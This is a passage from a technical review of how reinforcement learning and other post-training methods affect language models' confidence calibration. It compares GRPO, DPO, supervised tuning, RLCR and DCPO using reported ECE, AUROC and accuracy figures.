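This gives little weight to pairs that are already ranked correctly by a wide margin. With $\tau$ at 0.5, the value used for the larger model, a pair with a margin of −0.5 counts about 40 times as much as a pair with a margin of 2. CAPO also ignores right answers that had a very low probability under the original model, which may be lucky guesses, and wrong answers that had a very high probability, which may contain only a small mistake.

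On AIME 2025, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.63 after GRPO and 0.78 after CAPO. The 7-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.54 after GRPO and 0.79 after CAPO. Accuracy was similar or better with CAPO.

The mathematics shows that GRPO does not protect the ranking, but it does not prove that GRPO must damage it. Wang and colleagues ran GRPO without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which may have made the decline steeper. Their results are about ranking, not ECE.

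### Supervised tuning, GRPO and DPO on the same data

*Know When You're Wrong* trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in three ways on the same data and tested it on seven tasks. For classification, confidence was the probability of the chosen label, rescaled so that the labels' probabilities summed to one. For open-ended questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence.

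| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Neither GRPO nor DPO raised average ECE, although both "degraded confidence reliability" according to the abstract. GRPO increased accuracy by 2.4 points and reduced ECE by 2.8. It barely changed AUROC, so the drop in ECE is probably due mostly to fewer mistakes. DPO, however, lowered AUROC.

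The experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration after reinforcement learning, at least on tasks covered by the training data, as all seven were. It can't show what GRPO does to a well-calibrated model, because the starting model's developers had already trained it with GRPO.

One application shows how extreme the starting model's confidence was. The researchers let the models consult documents on trivia questions whenever confidence fell below a threshold. When the threshold was raised from 0.1 to 0.9, the starting model consulted documents on 31% of questions, up from 25%, because few of its confidence scores lay between those values. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%.

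### Confidence before and after reasoning

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning used correct solutions written by a larger reasoning model, and GRPO used a right-or-wrong reward. In on-policy distillation, the model wrote its own solutions and was trained to match the larger model's probabilities at each token.

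Their confidence score measures how concentrated the next-token probabilities are. They first computed it before the model had written anything, and used AUROC to test whether it predicted which problems the model would solve. They then had the model write many solutions to each problem, and compared a majority vote over all of them with a vote among the most confident 10%. The table shows results averaged over four sets of problems.

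| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |

The GRPO model's confidence was the least useful before reasoning and the most useful afterwards. Its AUROC of 0.320 before reasoning means the model usually began with lower confidence on problems it later solved than on those it failed. That score comes from the first token alone, so it may partly reflect how the model tends to begin a solution. On AIME 2024, the model's confidence was almost the same for right and wrong solutions at the start, but the gap grew as it reasoned.

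With distillation, the pattern reversed. Confidence was informative early on, but by the end wrong solutions had higher confidence than right ones. Supervised fine-tuning was most useful for stopping weak attempts midway. On AIME 2024, stopping the least confident solutions until 30% of the original tokens remained raised its accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%. The two AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so differences of a few points on them are uncertain.

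This is evidence that reasoning can make confidence more informative, even in a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. Li and colleagues measured ranking rather than ECE, but Michael and colleagues found that when reasoning models and chat models guessed ages at death, the reasoning models' stated confidence had a lower ECE. Those were different models, so something other than reasoning could explain the gap. In contrast, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models' calibration got worse with step-by-step reasoning when confidence was measured by agreement between repeated answers.

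### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward itself. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, gives an answer and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $o$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = o - (q - o)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

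$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The model's average reward is highest when it states $q = p$, its true chance of being right. That average is $p^2$, which is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the same reward encourages both honest confidence and accurate answers. With a 60% chance of being right, a model receives 0.36 on average if it states 60% and only 0.20 if it states 100%. Under PPO-C, an earlier correction whose reward changes linearly with confidence, stating 100% would give the higher average reward.

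Some proper scoring rules would not work. If the logarithmic score used in cross-entropy replaces the Brier term, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero receives 0, so the model would do better by choosing the wrong answer. The Brier term avoids this problem because its penalty is never more than 1.

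RLCR makes a model's stated confidence accurate, but it doesn't stop the answer probabilities from sharpening. For the options with chances of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, a model that always stated the true chance would get an average reward of 0.23 if it sampled its answers in those proportions, and 0.36 if it always chose the first option. A plot of the letter probabilities could therefore still look badly calibrated for a model that always chose the first option, even though its written 60% was accurate.

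Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. They tested the models on HotpotQA and six other question sets. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence, except in the third row, where the confidence comes from a second model trained to predict mistakes.

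| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward improved expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA and worsened it elsewhere. In both cases ECE equaled 100% minus the accuracy and AUROC was 0.50, as they would be if the model stated 100% confidence in every answer. The reward had never depended on the model's stated confidence. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and raised AUROC to 0.69, while lowering accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, its ECE was still large, at 0.21.

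On mathematics problems, ECE was 0.26 with the ordinary reward and 0.10 with RLCR. Adding a short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR gave the best calibration but significantly reduced accuracy on other subjects.

### Separating the answer from the confidence

Ma and colleagues retested RLCR on Qwen3-8B and found a larger loss of accuracy. Averaged over the five sets of mathematics problems, the RLCR model's ECE was 0.139, against 0.372 for the GRPO model's stated confidence. The RLCR model's accuracy was 56.5%. The GRPO model scored 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence and 60.4% when it didn't, so the loss is about one or four points, depending on the comparison.

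They attribute this to a conflict during training. If right answers tend to have higher confidence, a training step that makes right answers more likely also raises average confidence, which worsens calibration in an overconfident model. This is consistent with the mathematics of RLCR, which describes the best possible model, not how training reaches it.

Decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO) applies one reward to the tokens of the solution and another to the tokens of the stated confidence. The solution reward is the usual 0 or 1. The confidence reward increases as the stated number gets closer to a target, which combines the result of that solution with the share of correct solutions in its group. DCPO reached an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. Its gain over RLCR was mostly in accuracy.

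The confidence reward in DCPO does not always favour honest confidence, because it uses the plain distance from the target instead of the squared distance. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions to a problem are right, the model can't tell which ones, and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 80% for right solutions and 30% for wrong ones, and the model minimises its average distance by stating 80%. Using only the group's share as the target would remove this incentive to overstate confidence. But when Ma and colleagues tried this, ECE rose to 0.209, possibly because right and wrong solutions to the same problem then had the same target.
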